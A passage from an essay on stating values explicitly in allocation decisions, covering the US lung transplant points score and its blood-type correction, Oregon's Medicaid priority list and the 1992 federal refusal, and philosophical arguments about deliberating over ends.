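In the lung exercise, people compared six criteria in pairs, 15 in all, and made one further comparison between two kinds of efficiency. Five well-chosen answers are enough to determine six weights, so the answer to each of the other ten pairs can be inconsistent with them. People who finished in one session took eight minutes on average, or about 30 seconds per comparison. At the end, they could see the weights their answers implied.

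### What the participants preferred

Between August and October 2020, 196 people took part, of whom 44% were transplant hospital staff and 31% were patients. Most of the patient group were people who had already had a transplant, or their relatives, so people still waiting for an organ were poorly represented. Alcorn reminded the committee that this was not a public opinion survey.

He also calculated the results counting six groups equally, so that hospital staff would not dominate. The committee did the exercise as well. "Biology" in the table covers blood type, height and antibodies that make a match harder to find.

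| Criterion | Old rules (inferred) | Community | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% |
| Age (priority for children in the exercise) | 4% | 22% | 26% |
| Biology | 5% | 18% | 19% |
| Having been a living donor | – | 11% | 9% |
| Distance and efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% |

Alcorn's table gives the committee's weight on biology as 10%, but the correct figure is probably 19%. With 19%, the column adds up to 100% and the equity criteria add up to 54%, the share he reports elsewhere.

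Every group wanted distance to count for much less than it had under the old rules, but the groups disagreed about what should replace it. Only hospital staff ranked urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. These staff also cared more about efficiency, which is part of their job, than any other group did.

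The public's weights differed most from those in the old lung allocation score. The public gave urgency 36% and survival 64% of the combined weight, almost the reverse of the old score's two-thirds and one-third. Suppose Ann would probably live 100 days of the next year without a transplant and 300 with one, and Bob would probably live 200 days without and 360 with. If the score adds the weighted days with a transplant and subtracts the weighted days without one, the old weights put Ann first, by 33 to −13, but the public's weights put Bob first, by 158 to 156. Equal weights would rank them by the days each would gain, 200 for Ann and 160 for Bob.

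One participant asked for something like that last method, saying that people should not have to choose between urgency and survival because the benefit of a transplant is the difference between the two. Another gave urgency the highest possible rating but admitted not quite understanding the alternative. Some patients and hospital staff gave extreme answers in favour of urgency and others in favour of survival, so the averages were fairly close to the middle. A committee that saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that the participants held moderate views.

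### From weights to predicted outcomes

The committee had said from the start that the majority's answers would not bind it, partly because federal law limits how much a patient's location can count. It also needed to know what effects any set of weights would have. Transplant committees had usually picked weights, simulated the results and revised the weights if they disliked the results, much as San Francisco's officials revised their timetables.

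*Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool from MIT that reverses this order. Users set targets for outcomes, and the tool searches for weights that would meet them. In one example, a user asks for as few deaths as possible, a median distance of no more than 200 nautical miles and a transplant rate for children at least as high as before. The resulting weights reduce predicted deaths from 1,077 to 932.

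The tool relies on a simulator that replays lung allocation from 2009 to 2011 under different rules. Each simulation takes a long time, so the researchers simulate a sample of random weights and fit an approximation to each outcome:

deaths ≈ β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₆w₆ + γ

Here w₁ to w₆ are the weights on the six criteria, and β₁ to β₆ measure how much deaths change as each weight changes. Similar formulas approximate distance and transplant rates. With these formulas, the program needs only seconds to find the weights with the fewest predicted deaths. This speed depends on assuming that an extra point of weight on a criterion always has the same effect, whatever the other weights are.

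The targets also contain value judgments. In the researchers' worked example, the gaps in transplant rates between age groups, sexes, heights and blood types must be no larger than under the old rules. This limit rules out policies that would make inequality worse, but it treats the existing inequality as acceptable.

The committee used the analysis to set two weights. When the researchers plotted deaths against distance, the curve bent where distance had a weight of about 10%. Below that weight, lungs travelled further but few additional patients survived, and above it deaths rose quickly. The committee chose 10%. The bend made this an easy choice, but the committee still had to judge how much travel it would accept to prevent a death.

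To study the weight on biology, the researchers examined 10,000 random sets of weights. More weight on biology increased transplants for people with blood type O and reduced them for everyone else, and a very large weight could widen the gaps between blood types. The committee chose 15% for biology, including 5% for blood type. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports that urgency and survival together make up 50% of the adopted score. Another 25% is for children and living donors.

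| Criteria | Community, 2020 | Committee, 2020 | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency and survival | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| Children and living donors | 33% | 35% | 25% |
| Biology | 18% | 19% | 15% |
| Distance and efficiency | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The final weights therefore kept the community's weight for distance but shifted 13 percentage points to urgency and survival, mostly from children and living donors. The final weights differed slightly more from the committee's earlier answers, which had given children and living donors 35%, than from the community's.

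A criterion's weight can differ from its effect on who gets lungs. The community gave living donors 11%, but *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, found that fewer than ten of them had joined the waiting list, so even a large weight on this criterion hardly affects allocation. Every candidate has some urgency, but most have similar levels. In Lyden and colleagues' data, the median candidate could expect to live 328 of the next 365 days without a transplant. Unless the scale stretches small differences, other criteria will often determine the order among these patients.

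Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, conclude that communities should be asked which outcomes they want, such as fewer deaths, and that computers should calculate the weights. This would spare people a calculation they cannot do in their heads. However, some people care about the rule itself. A participant may think that someone who donated a kidney deserves priority, even if that priority doesn't improve any measured outcome. A tool that accepts only outcome targets could leave out this view.

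### Results since March 2023

Several monitoring reports compare the periods before and after the new score took effect. OPTN (2024) covers the first year, OPTN (2023) covers the first six months, and HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* covers the first three months.

| Measure | Before | After | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | 281 | 327 | One year |
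| Deaths and removals for being too sick, per 100 patient-years | 24 | 17 | One year |
| Lung-only transplants | 1,387 | 1,543 | Six months |
| Deaths and removals for being too sick | 111 | 82 | Six months |
| Median distance in nautical miles | 193 | 344 | Three months |

Waiting-list mortality fell by 29% in the first year. The 18-month report also found lower mortality, and no change in survival six months after transplant. But the median travel distance rose by 78%.

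The forecasts had predicted a larger drop than the actual 29%. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) included a prediction that deaths on the waiting list within a year would fall from 435 to 260, a 40% drop. In simulations by Valapour and colleagues, these deaths fell by 36% to 47%, depending on the weights. The comparison is rough because the forecasts counted only deaths, while the monitoring report measured a rate that also includes patients who became too sick for a transplant.

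The reports also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score, because they all compare one period with another and donor numbers were changing. The OPTN/SRTR annual lung report for 2024 describes a large increase in donors, especially older donors and people who donated after their hearts had stopped. More lungs would probably have meant more transplants and fewer deaths under the old rules as well.

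### The blood type correction

People with blood type O can only receive lungs from type O donors, but type O lungs are compatible with every blood type. The old rules generally offered lungs first to candidates with the donor's blood type (OPTN, 2023), which kept many type O lungs for type O patients. The new score dropped that rule and gave extra points to people whose blood type made a match harder to find.

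The simulations predicted that type O patients would receive transplants at a higher rate, but in the first three months their transplants fell from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type increased. The network then found that the simulations had allowed type O patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The MIT tool used a simulator from the same registry, so its analysis of blood type may have had the same fault, though Lyden and colleagues do not say whether it did.

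The stated weight alone gave a misleading idea of how much blood type counted. It was 5%, but a type O candidate received only 0.455 of the five available points. Each criterion has a scale that converts a patient's details into a share of the maximum points, and the scale for blood type started far too low.

On 27 September 2023, the network raised the points for type O to 5, for type B from 0.24 to 2.24 and for type A from 0.05 to 0.30. Type AB patients, who can receive lungs from donors of any blood type, stayed at zero. Lyden and colleagues found that the transplant rate for type O rose by 29%, after adjusting for differences such as urgency and height. The type O rate was still about half the rate for type A patients before the change.

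They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the beginning, with the same total number of transplants. About 58 more type O patients would have received lungs, and about 58 fewer patients with types A and B. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105, with between four and five fewer among type O patients and about as many more among the others. These estimates are exploratory, but they suggest that the correction mainly made allocation fairer, so a committee that judged policies only by total deaths would have had no reason to make it.

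The change also reduced the advantage of taller candidates, because changing one criterion in a score affects how much all the others matter. Before the change, a candidate 175 cm tall had a transplant rate 65% higher than one 160 cm tall with otherwise similar characteristics. Afterwards, the difference was 42%, although nobody had altered the points for height.

The error was factual, and monitoring exposed it. The committee still aimed to help patients who are hard to match, so more discussion of values would probably not have prevented the error. The published score made the repair easier because the network could compare a clear prediction with the results, find the scale responsible and replace three numbers within seven months. In the meantime, doctors could request exceptions to a patient's score. The number of registrations with such requests rose from 38 to 120 in the first three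 months, and Lyden and colleagues report that type O patients received a disproportionate share of exceptions.

### Other organs and hospitals that adapt

In 2020, the network planned to convert kidneys and pancreases to a points score next, then livers and intestines, and finally hearts. Progress has been slow. According to HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), the kidney committee was still modelling and optimising possible policies. Temple's *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) lists recently optimised weights in an appendix but is mostly about efficiency. The committee was trying to reduce the number of unused kidneys, define which kidneys are hard to place and perhaps create a faster route for them. In February 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues described the heart score as still in development.

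Kidneys are harder to allocate by ranking because hospitals turn down so many of them. A hospital usually accepts donor lungs within the first few offers, so the order of the list largely determines who gets them. With kidneys, the organisation placing the organ may receive many refusals, and it sometimes bypasses the list to avoid wasting the organ. Anagnostides and colleagues cite research showing that this practice rose from 2% of kidney allocations in 2020 to 18% in 2023. Weights have little influence on organs allocated outside the ranking, so a simulation of kidney policy has to predict how hospitals and placement organisations will behave as well as how the formula will rank patients.

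Anagnostides and colleagues argue that hospitals respond to the incentives in allocation rules, and their main example is heart transplants. In 2018, new rules gave relatively high priority to patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart, and lower priority to patients with a longer-lasting implanted pump. The share of heart transplant patients who had a balloon pump beforehand then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Balloon pumps can cause bleeding and other harm, so if doctors used them to move patients up the list, the new rules made some patients' treatment riskier.

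Some patients may have had good medical reasons for the pump, so the increase doesn't prove that doctors were gaming the system. The researchers also acknowledge the view that a doctor who raises a patient's priority may be correcting a score that underestimates how sick the patient is. A continuous score should weaken the incentive, because a small change in treatment no longer moves a patient into a new category, but the incentive remains. The evidence so far is about hearts allocated by category, not lungs allocated by the new score.

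The lung committee rejected a proposal to let a hospital give the lungs it was offered to any of its patients whose score was close enough to that of the patient at the top, because members feared that hospitals would use a high-scoring "magnet" patient to attract lungs for others. It also declined to reward hospitals that seemed likely to accept an organ, partly because doing so could reinforce bad habits.

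People can also state their values strategically. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that a small rural hospital gains if distance counts for less, while a large urban one loses, so staff at each may adjust their answers to favor their own hospital. The high weight that organ recovery staff gave to efficiency could reflect self-interest or experience of problems that other participants never see, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

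### Evidence about the committee's deliberation

Papalexopoulos and colleagues write that their method kept a potentially heated debate civil and focused on evidence, helped committee members reach a consensus, and shortened the time needed to develop the policy. This is the most direct evidence that deliberation improved, but it comes from the people who built the tool and staff of the organisation that used it. They did not measure how the committee deliberated or compare it with a committee that lacked the tool. A discussion can also become more civil because members accept a computer's answer too readily, which would be especially concerning if the simulation contained an error.

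The weights in the final policy differ from the committee members' first answers in 2020. Members may have learned from the predicted outcomes, deferred to the analysts or adjusted to legal requirements. A record of each member's reasons before and after seeing the simulations would help distinguish these explanations.

Publishing weights can be justified even if it does not improve deliberation. In *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation*, a paper for the network's ethics committee, Messick (2021) argues that a composite score makes it clearer how criteria are weighed against each other. Messick also warns that the change to this score must not disproportionately burden vulnerable groups. Publishing the weights let outsiders examine them, and the network offered a public tool that let anyone change the weights and see how the order of patients changed.

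Even when the formula is public, decisions about changing it may not be. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) published a letter stating that proposed changes to the score had no confirmed start date, which made it hard for patients to understand how the changes might affect their scores and waiting times. The letter also raised concerns about how the lung committee's unanimous recommendations had been considered.

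## Oregon's ranked list of treatments and the case for leaving values unstated

In 1989, Oregon's legislature asked a new Health Services Commission to rank almost every treatment in medicine from most to least important, a broader task than the lung committee's, which was to weigh a few criteria for one scarce organ. The commission's 11 members were five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, which pays for poor Americans' health care with federal and state money, to everyone below the poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. Legislators would decide how far down the list the budget could reach, but they could not change the order.

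Oregon had already made a choice of this kind without a list. In 1987, legislators moved Medicaid money from organ transplants, which help few people at great expense, to care for pregnant women. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked for the programme they describe, report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the legislature realised it had no method for such decisions that was both effective and accountable.

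### A price for a year of good health

Each entry on the list paired a condition with a treatment. In May 1990, the commission produced a draft ranking from this formula:

cost per year of good health = C / (NB × D)

C is the cost of treating one patient and D is the number of years the benefit lasts. NB, the net benefit, is the improvement in quality of life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). The lower the result, the higher the treatment ranked.

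Net benefit combined facts with values. Doctors estimated patients' condition five years later with and without treatment. In a telephone survey, 1,001 residents rated symptoms and disabilities from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, worked through the example of surgery for chronic ear infections in a 1992 evaluation, which *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces.

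| Five years later | Value | Without surgery | With surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Trouble thinking clearly, limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Average value | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The net benefit is 0.962 − 0.721 = 0.241. The surgery cost 1,500 dollars and its benefit lasted 69 years, so a year of good health cost 1,500 / (0.241 × 69), or about 90 dollars. More than half of the benefit comes from the doctors' estimate that 15% of untreated patients would be dead within five years, which seems very high for an ear infection. An error in that estimate could move the treatment as far on the list as a change in anyone's values could.

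In *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991), David Hadorn, a doctor who had advised the commission, published figures for some of the oddest results. One concerned ectopic pregnancy, a condition in which the embryo grows outside the womb and which can kill the woman if untreated.

| Treatment | Cost | Net benefit | Years it lasts | Cost per year of good health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap for a tooth with exposed pulp | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | $117.60 |
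| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $117.80 |

(The net benefits are rounded, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the others.) The tooth cap ranked one place above the operation. For the price of one operation, the state could cap 105 teeth. Each cap gives a small benefit for four years, and together they add up to about 34 years of good health, about the same as the operation gives one woman.

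Both treatments were in the top quarter of a list of about 1,600, so the state would probably have paid for both. But the commissioners could not defend the order. DiPrete and Coffman recall that all of them, doctors or not, found that the list conflicted with their own judgment. For example, correcting teeth misaligned by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious illnesses.

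### What went wrong with the first list

Oregon asked people what mattered to them, put their answers into a formula, and got a ranking that nobody would accept. On one reading, this shows that stating values explicitly doesn't work. Hadorn thought instead that the formula had left out a value most people hold, which philosophers call the rule of rescue. When an identifiable person is about to die and someone can save them, people feel a duty to do so even if the money would produce more health elsewhere. On his reading, the list was useful because it made this omission obvious.

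Both readings depend on the commission having put reasonable numbers into its formula, and Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, give reason to doubt that it did. The order of the 1990 list had a correlation of 0.99 with cost-effectiveness estimates based on Oregon's own data, so the commission had applied its formula faithfully, but the correlation with estimates from the economic literature was −0.08. Published estimates have faults too, but a list with almost no correlation to them is a poor test of whether people can accept a ranking by cost-effectiveness.

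The survey had problems too. By the residents' ratings, being overweight or having acne took 0.215 off the value of a year, while seizures, blackouts or coma took off only 0.114. In an earlier Californian survey, described in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, loss of consciousness took off 0.407. Oregon's interviewers had presented seizures, blackouts or coma as part of the worst possible state, in which the person was also bedridden and in a hospital or nursing home, so the low figure may reflect how little these symptoms add to a life that is already terrible. The commission also overruled residents on one rating. They had taken 0.123 off for being on prescribed medicine or a diet, and the commission changed this to zero because it did not consider taking medicine a serious problem.

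Some critics thought better data would not have helped. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) argued that nobody can measure the relief of suffering against the partial recovery of a physical ability. It also said the method assumed medicine exists only to cure people or improve their functioning, although Medicaid spent more on nursing homes than on any other service.

A psychological experiment complicates Hadorn's explanation. In *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, Baron and Ubel (2001) had 70 people rate how much good 16 treatments did, taking cost into account. The researchers then showed each person a ranking made from that person's own ratings, with the costs listed, and asked which treatments were in the wrong place. Forty-seven wanted changes, and they tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up. They had considered cost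 when rating the treatments one at a time, but paid less attention to it when looking at the list.

Baron and Ubel call this a prominence effect, in which people comparing options concentrate on whichever attribute seems most important, here the benefit to each patient. If they are right, Oregon's commissioners might have disliked any ranking that gave cost much weight, including one based on their own values. The effect was weak, though. The average correlation between a treatment's cost and people's wish to move it up the ranking was about 0.11. A defender of the rule of rescue could also reply that caring about how much each patient gains is a value in its own right, and that people made their mistake in the ratings.

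The commissioners could see that a tooth cap was in the wrong place, but they could not tell why from the ranking. A bad estimate, a misused rating scale and a missing value can all produce the same ranking error, and each needs a different fix.

### Categories, and moves by hand

The Oregon Health Services Commission replaced the formula with a three-stage method, described in its *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991). It began by sorting treatments into 17 categories. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person who needed it, and how essential it was to basic care. Infertility treatment, for instance, might get 10 for its value to the individual but 2 for its value to society. The commissioners also decided how much each score should count, compared their answers and revised them.

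Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by net benefit, leaving out cost. The commissioners then went through the list line by line and moved treatments that seemed out of place, using a test of "reasonableness" based on public health, cost, effectiveness and how common the condition was.

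The new list of 709 entries put rescue treatments at the top, which supports Hadorn's reading. But much of the correction came from judgments that no one could reproduce from the stated rules. Tengs and colleagues found that the correlation between the list and Oregon's cost-effectiveness data had fallen from 0.99 to 0.06. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that in the summer of 1991 legislators raised Medicaid spending by 10% and covered entries 1 through 587.

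### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission because Medicaid uses federal money. On 3 August 1992, the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. His department concluded, in an analysis that Terdal also reproduces, that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a nondisabled person's. Using that premise would conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act.

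The department objected mainly to the telephone survey. Research had found that people without a disability rate life with a disability lower than disabled people do, and the commission acknowledged the same pattern in Oregon in its own report. The state's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the final list. But when Oregon's analysts replaced all the survey values with 0.5, more than 120 treatments moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161.

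The department also objected to the ranking of particular treatments. A liver transplant for cirrhosis caused by alcohol was at line 690, below the cut-off, while a transplant for other cirrhosis was at line 366. The department saw no medical reason for the difference and regarded alcoholism as a disability. It also objected to the commission's use of "quality of life" and "ability to function", two of the values that Oregonians had put forward at public meetings.

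The dispute was hard to settle because a single scale cannot both value the lives of disabled and nondisabled patients equally and give credit for curing paralysis. Residents' ratings took 0.373 off a full-health score of 1 for having to use a walker or wheelchair. A treatment that saves a patient's life but leaves her in a wheelchair therefore scores 0.627 for each year she lives, while one that restores another patient to full health scores 1. Disability advocates saw this as valuing the first patient's life less. But the commission could not simply set the 0.373 to zero, because the same number measures the benefit of helping someone walk again, and that treatment would then count for nothing.

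Oregon removed the survey results, and the federal government approved a revised plan on 19 March 1993, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*. DiPrete and Coffman say that the commissioners did not think their method was biased but agreed to the change so that more people could get care. As they understood the federal position, priorities could depend only on whether a treatment prevented death and on what it cost. The commissioners then relied more on their collective judgment, which brought many of the values from the meetings and the survey back into the list.

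This outcome supports both sides of the argument about explicitness. Publishing the list let federal lawyers compare line 366 with line 690, which they could not have done if hospitals had turned patients away one at a time. But the remedy made the values harder to inspect, because someone who suspected that the 1993 list undervalued disabled people no longer had a weight of 0.373 to challenge.

### Agreements that depend on silence

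In *Tragic Choices* (1978), Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt gave a general account of why governments might prefer not to state such values. They distinguished deciding how much of a scarce good to provide from deciding who receives it. When lives are at stake, either decision can contradict a belief the society wants to keep, such as that life has no price or that all lives count equally. On this view, an official who announces that a year of life is worth at most 118 dollars does harm, even if the state has always spent money as though some such limit existed. Societies therefore use institutions that spread or obscure the choice, such as juries, which decide without giving reasons. They also change methods when the harm from one becomes too obvious.

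Calabresi and Bobbitt knew that concealment sacrifices honesty. It also prevents people from objecting to a rule, because they do not know it exists. This harms a poor patient whom a hospital quietly turns away more than a rich one who can pay for treatment elsewhere.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people react when someone makes such a trade-off openly. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues had some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on either a liver transplant for a young boy or the hospital's other needs. Others read that he had to choose which of two dying children would get a single liver. Participants respected the administrator more if he thought for a long time about which child to save, but they thought worse of him if he hesitated between the boy and the money, even if he saved the boy.

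This finding is awkward for a public body, because citizens should want it to deliberate carefully. But the hospital's million dollars would also have treated patients. If the story had named one of them, the same decision would have looked like the choice between two children. The outrage therefore depends partly on how someone describes a trade-off, so it is weak evidence that making the trade-off is wrong. It is better evidence that officials who publish a table of costs and benefits will face a political backlash.

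Cass Sunstein's argument for leaving values unstated applies even when stating them would shock no one. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar observed that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case. Judges may reach the same verdict for different reasons, or for reasons they never work out in full. Sunstein thought such agreements save time, let people with opposing convictions live together, spare the losing side from hearing that its deepest beliefs are mistaken, and leave room for people to change their minds later.

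Suppose one board member choosing among the four clinic sites would give access a weight of 0.45, another would give it 0.55, and both prefer site B. If an analyst insists that they settle on a single weight before choosing, they will argue about a difference that has no effect on the decision. But if the owner of B then sells to someone else, the first member prefers C, by about 65 points to 57, and the second prefers A, by 63 to about 60. Their agreement on B doesn't help them make the new choice, or help a clerk or a program that has to apply the board's policy to 50 other towns.

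Vague principles can also hide disagreement. At 47 community meetings, about 1,000 Oregonians produced an unranked list of 13 values, including equity, quality of life and personal responsibility. Most people can support such a list because they cannot tell from it who will go without treatment. Boston's school committee voted unanimously for its criteria, but that agreement did not last once families saw the timetable.

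### Programs that need an objective

Values are harder to leave unstated when officials hand a decision to software. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle notes that a machine-learning system needs a precise objective, while many policies have none because they began as compromises between people with different aims. Legislators can agree on the criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether the purpose is to save jobs or to get the money back. Someone who automates the lending decisions has to choose one aim or give each a weight. People can also agree on sentencing guidelines while disagreeing about whether prison should punish offenders or reform them.

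Coyle and Weller argue in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges* that some of the hardest problems in explaining machine-learning systems concern the accountability of the organisations that use them, rather than the technology. Having to state an objective can expose a trade-off that officials had hidden, perhaps even from themselves. Coyle thinks this might eventually be healthy for democracies, but she calls it uncomfortable and doubts it will resolve conflicts where people already distrust the police or the welfare office.

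Rediet Abebe and colleagues are more hopeful in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They argue that formalising a problem for a computer forces people to define it, and that the definition can change how others understand the problem and what they would do about it. When people have to write down the objective, citizens have a chance to dispute it. Abebe and colleagues also warn that technical work can treat unjust features of the present as fixed. For example, using a program to rank treatments within a Medicaid budget does not prompt anyone to ask whether the budget is large enough.

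Whether debate is useful depends on when it happens. Coyle's main example is the algorithm that set British school grades in 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams. Officials wanted to prevent grade inflation, so the algorithm mostly matched each school's results to those of earlier years. An excellent pupil at a school with poor past results could therefore lose a grade she deserved. Small classes were exempt because they provided too little data, which mostly helped private schools. The government published the method only after the results had caused an uproar. Coyle suggests that statisticians might have warned the government if it had stated its aim earlier. In this case, ambiguity postponed the argument until thousands of pupils had lost university places, rather than protecting a compromise.

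Amsterdam did state its aim early. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, an investigation that MIT Technology Review published with two European newsrooms in June 2025, describes a system the city built to flag welfare applications for investigation. Officials defined fairness to mean that wrongful flags should fall equally on different groups. An early version wrongly flagged too many applicants who were not Dutch, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live trial, the system instead wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants and more women, and the city abandoned it.

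The city had committed to a measurable standard, so it could tell that the system had failed, and it stopped the project. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project for a different reason. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, and no definition of equal error could resolve that objection.

Another difficulty is that a published aim tells citizens little if people inside the system are working towards a different one. An example is WISeR, an experiment scheduled to begin in January 2026 in Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Private companies will use AI and other tools to review certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. The stated purpose is to reduce wasteful and inappropriate care, and the companies earn a share of the spending they avert. Critics point out that the companies therefore gain from refusing appropriate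 care too, although the government requires clinicians to make the final decision to refuse and adjusts payments for quality. The scheme's values are therefore found in its payment formula as well as its statement of purpose.

### Calculating first, then arguing

Few health systems have gone to either extreme. In *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb*, the health economist Austin Frakt treats Oregon as a warning against relying on cost-effectiveness alone, a mistake he says almost nobody makes because bodies that use cost-effectiveness also consider fairness and other ethical questions. One of his examples is NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. Its committees start with an estimate of what a treatment costs per year of good health, hear from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and publish their reasons.

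Under this arrangement, the calculation does not have to contain every value, because a committee can depart from it. But committees may do so for the patients with the best lobbyists. NICE has partly addressed this by turning a recurring exception into a rule. Since 2022, it has multiplied the health gains from treating the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. With the 1.7 multiplier, a treatment that costs 34,000 pounds per year of good health counts as if it cost 20,000. That multiplier is as open to dispute as any of Oregon's weights, but it applies equally to every manufacturer.

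Oregon eventually went back to a formula as well. In 2006, the commission sorted treatments into nine categories and gave each a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for care that makes no real difference. The new score is:

category weight × sum of impact scores × effectiveness × need for medical care

The impact scores cover years of healthy life, suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of those affected and the prevention of complications. Suppose a treatment for a fatal disease (category weight 40) scores 10 for healthy life, 3 for suffering and 4 for effectiveness, and every patient needs care. It gets 40 × (10 + 3) × 4 = 2,080 points. A remedy for a complaint that would clear up by itself (category weight 5) scores 1 for suffering and 5 for being fully effective, so it gets 5 × 1 × 5 = 25. A low price would not move the remedy above the treatment, because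 the commission uses cost only to break ties.

The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* reports that the commissioners moved fewer than 5% of the lines by hand under this method, compared with more than 70% under the previous one. This is the best evidence that a group can learn from a bad formula and write a better one, though it took the commissioners 16 years. It is less clear that they had settled permanently how high to rank rescue, because the category for curing or slowing fatal diseases, whose acute cases had headed the 1991 list, now came sixth of nine, below prevention and the management of chronic illness. DiPrete and Coffman add that the change would hardly affect which treatments the state paid for.

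When the commission made cost a tie-breaker, it also stopped stating the trade-off between money and health that had caused the trouble in 1990. Legislators still make that trade-off when they decide how far down the list to fund treatments, but they can do so without stating how much they would pay for a year of life.

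## Whether values can be settled before the choice

Oregon's commissioners discovered how much they cared about rescuing dying patients when they saw a tooth cap ranked above a life-saving operation. If people often find out what they value by looking at particular options, they may not yet be able to give criteria and weights when asked for them beforehand. Philosophers have argued that deliberation partly consists of working out one's aims, that some options can't be measured on a common scale, and that stating a value can change it. These arguments count against some kinds of explicit specification much more than others.

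### Working out what an aim requires

In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), the philosopher David Wiggins observed that people typically start with a very vague description of what they want, such as a satisfying profession or an amusing evening. Before they can look for ways to get it, they have to decide what would count as getting it. He called this kind of deliberation "a search for the best specification".

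Suppose the graduate spends a week at a law firm and dislikes having no say in which clients she helps. She has learned something about what makes a career good for her. She had never had clients before, so she could hardly have put "choice of clients" on a list beforehand.

Aurel Kolnai had made a related point in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), which disputes Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and not ends. Aristotle's example was a doctor, who considers how to heal a patient but not whether to. Kolnai replied that means usually affect other things a person cares about, so choosing between them involves weighing ends. If the graduate can become a lawyer only by moving away from her parents, she has to decide how much a legal career matters to her compared with living near them.

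John Dewey went further in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), arguing that people cannot sensibly judge an end apart from what it takes to reach it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork, in which villagers discover the taste when a house burns down with pigs inside, and afterwards burn down houses whenever they want pork. They value the meal without considering the loss of the house. Dewey also used the example of a doctor, but he thought that "health" alone gives a doctor too little to aim at, and that the doctor works out what it means for a particular patient by examining the patient and finding out what is wrong.

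People can accept these arguments and still state their aims. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson described how someone can make an aim more specific by adding clauses about what, where, when, how or for whom. Anything that satisfies the new version must also satisfy the old one. "A good career" might become "a career in which I choose whom I help, within an hour of my parents". Richardson thought a specification was reasonable if it made the person's aims fit together better. The person ends up with a more useful explicit statement of values than the original, but reaches it while deliberating.

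The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, whose studies of missing objectives were discussed earlier, can accept most of this. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), he advises people to think about their values before they look for options, but he treats the first list of objectives as a draft. One technique he uses to improve it is to ask people to describe good, bad and imaginary options and explain what makes them good or bad, so particular cases help to produce the list in his method too.

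Keeney also has a good reason for beginning with values. People who start from the available options tend to notice only the aims that distinguish those options. If the graduate has two job offers, both in London, she may never consider whether she wants to live there. A draft written before she sees the offers could prompt her to look elsewhere.

### How a draft can be tested

If people are allowed to revise their values after seeing the options, they could adjust them to justify whatever they already want. John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), suggests how to guard against this. People compare general principles with their firmest judgments about particular cases. When the two conflict, they may change either one, and they continue until principles and judgments agree.

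The clinic board can treat its weight on access as a principle and its preferences among sites as judgments. Suppose members begin with a weight of 0.6, which puts A first, but discussion convinces them all that B is better. They could accept A, look for a criterion they have left out, or lower the weight below 4/7 (about 0.57). If they considered only this decision, any weight between 3/7 and 4/7 would put B first, and the new weight would do little more than record their choice.

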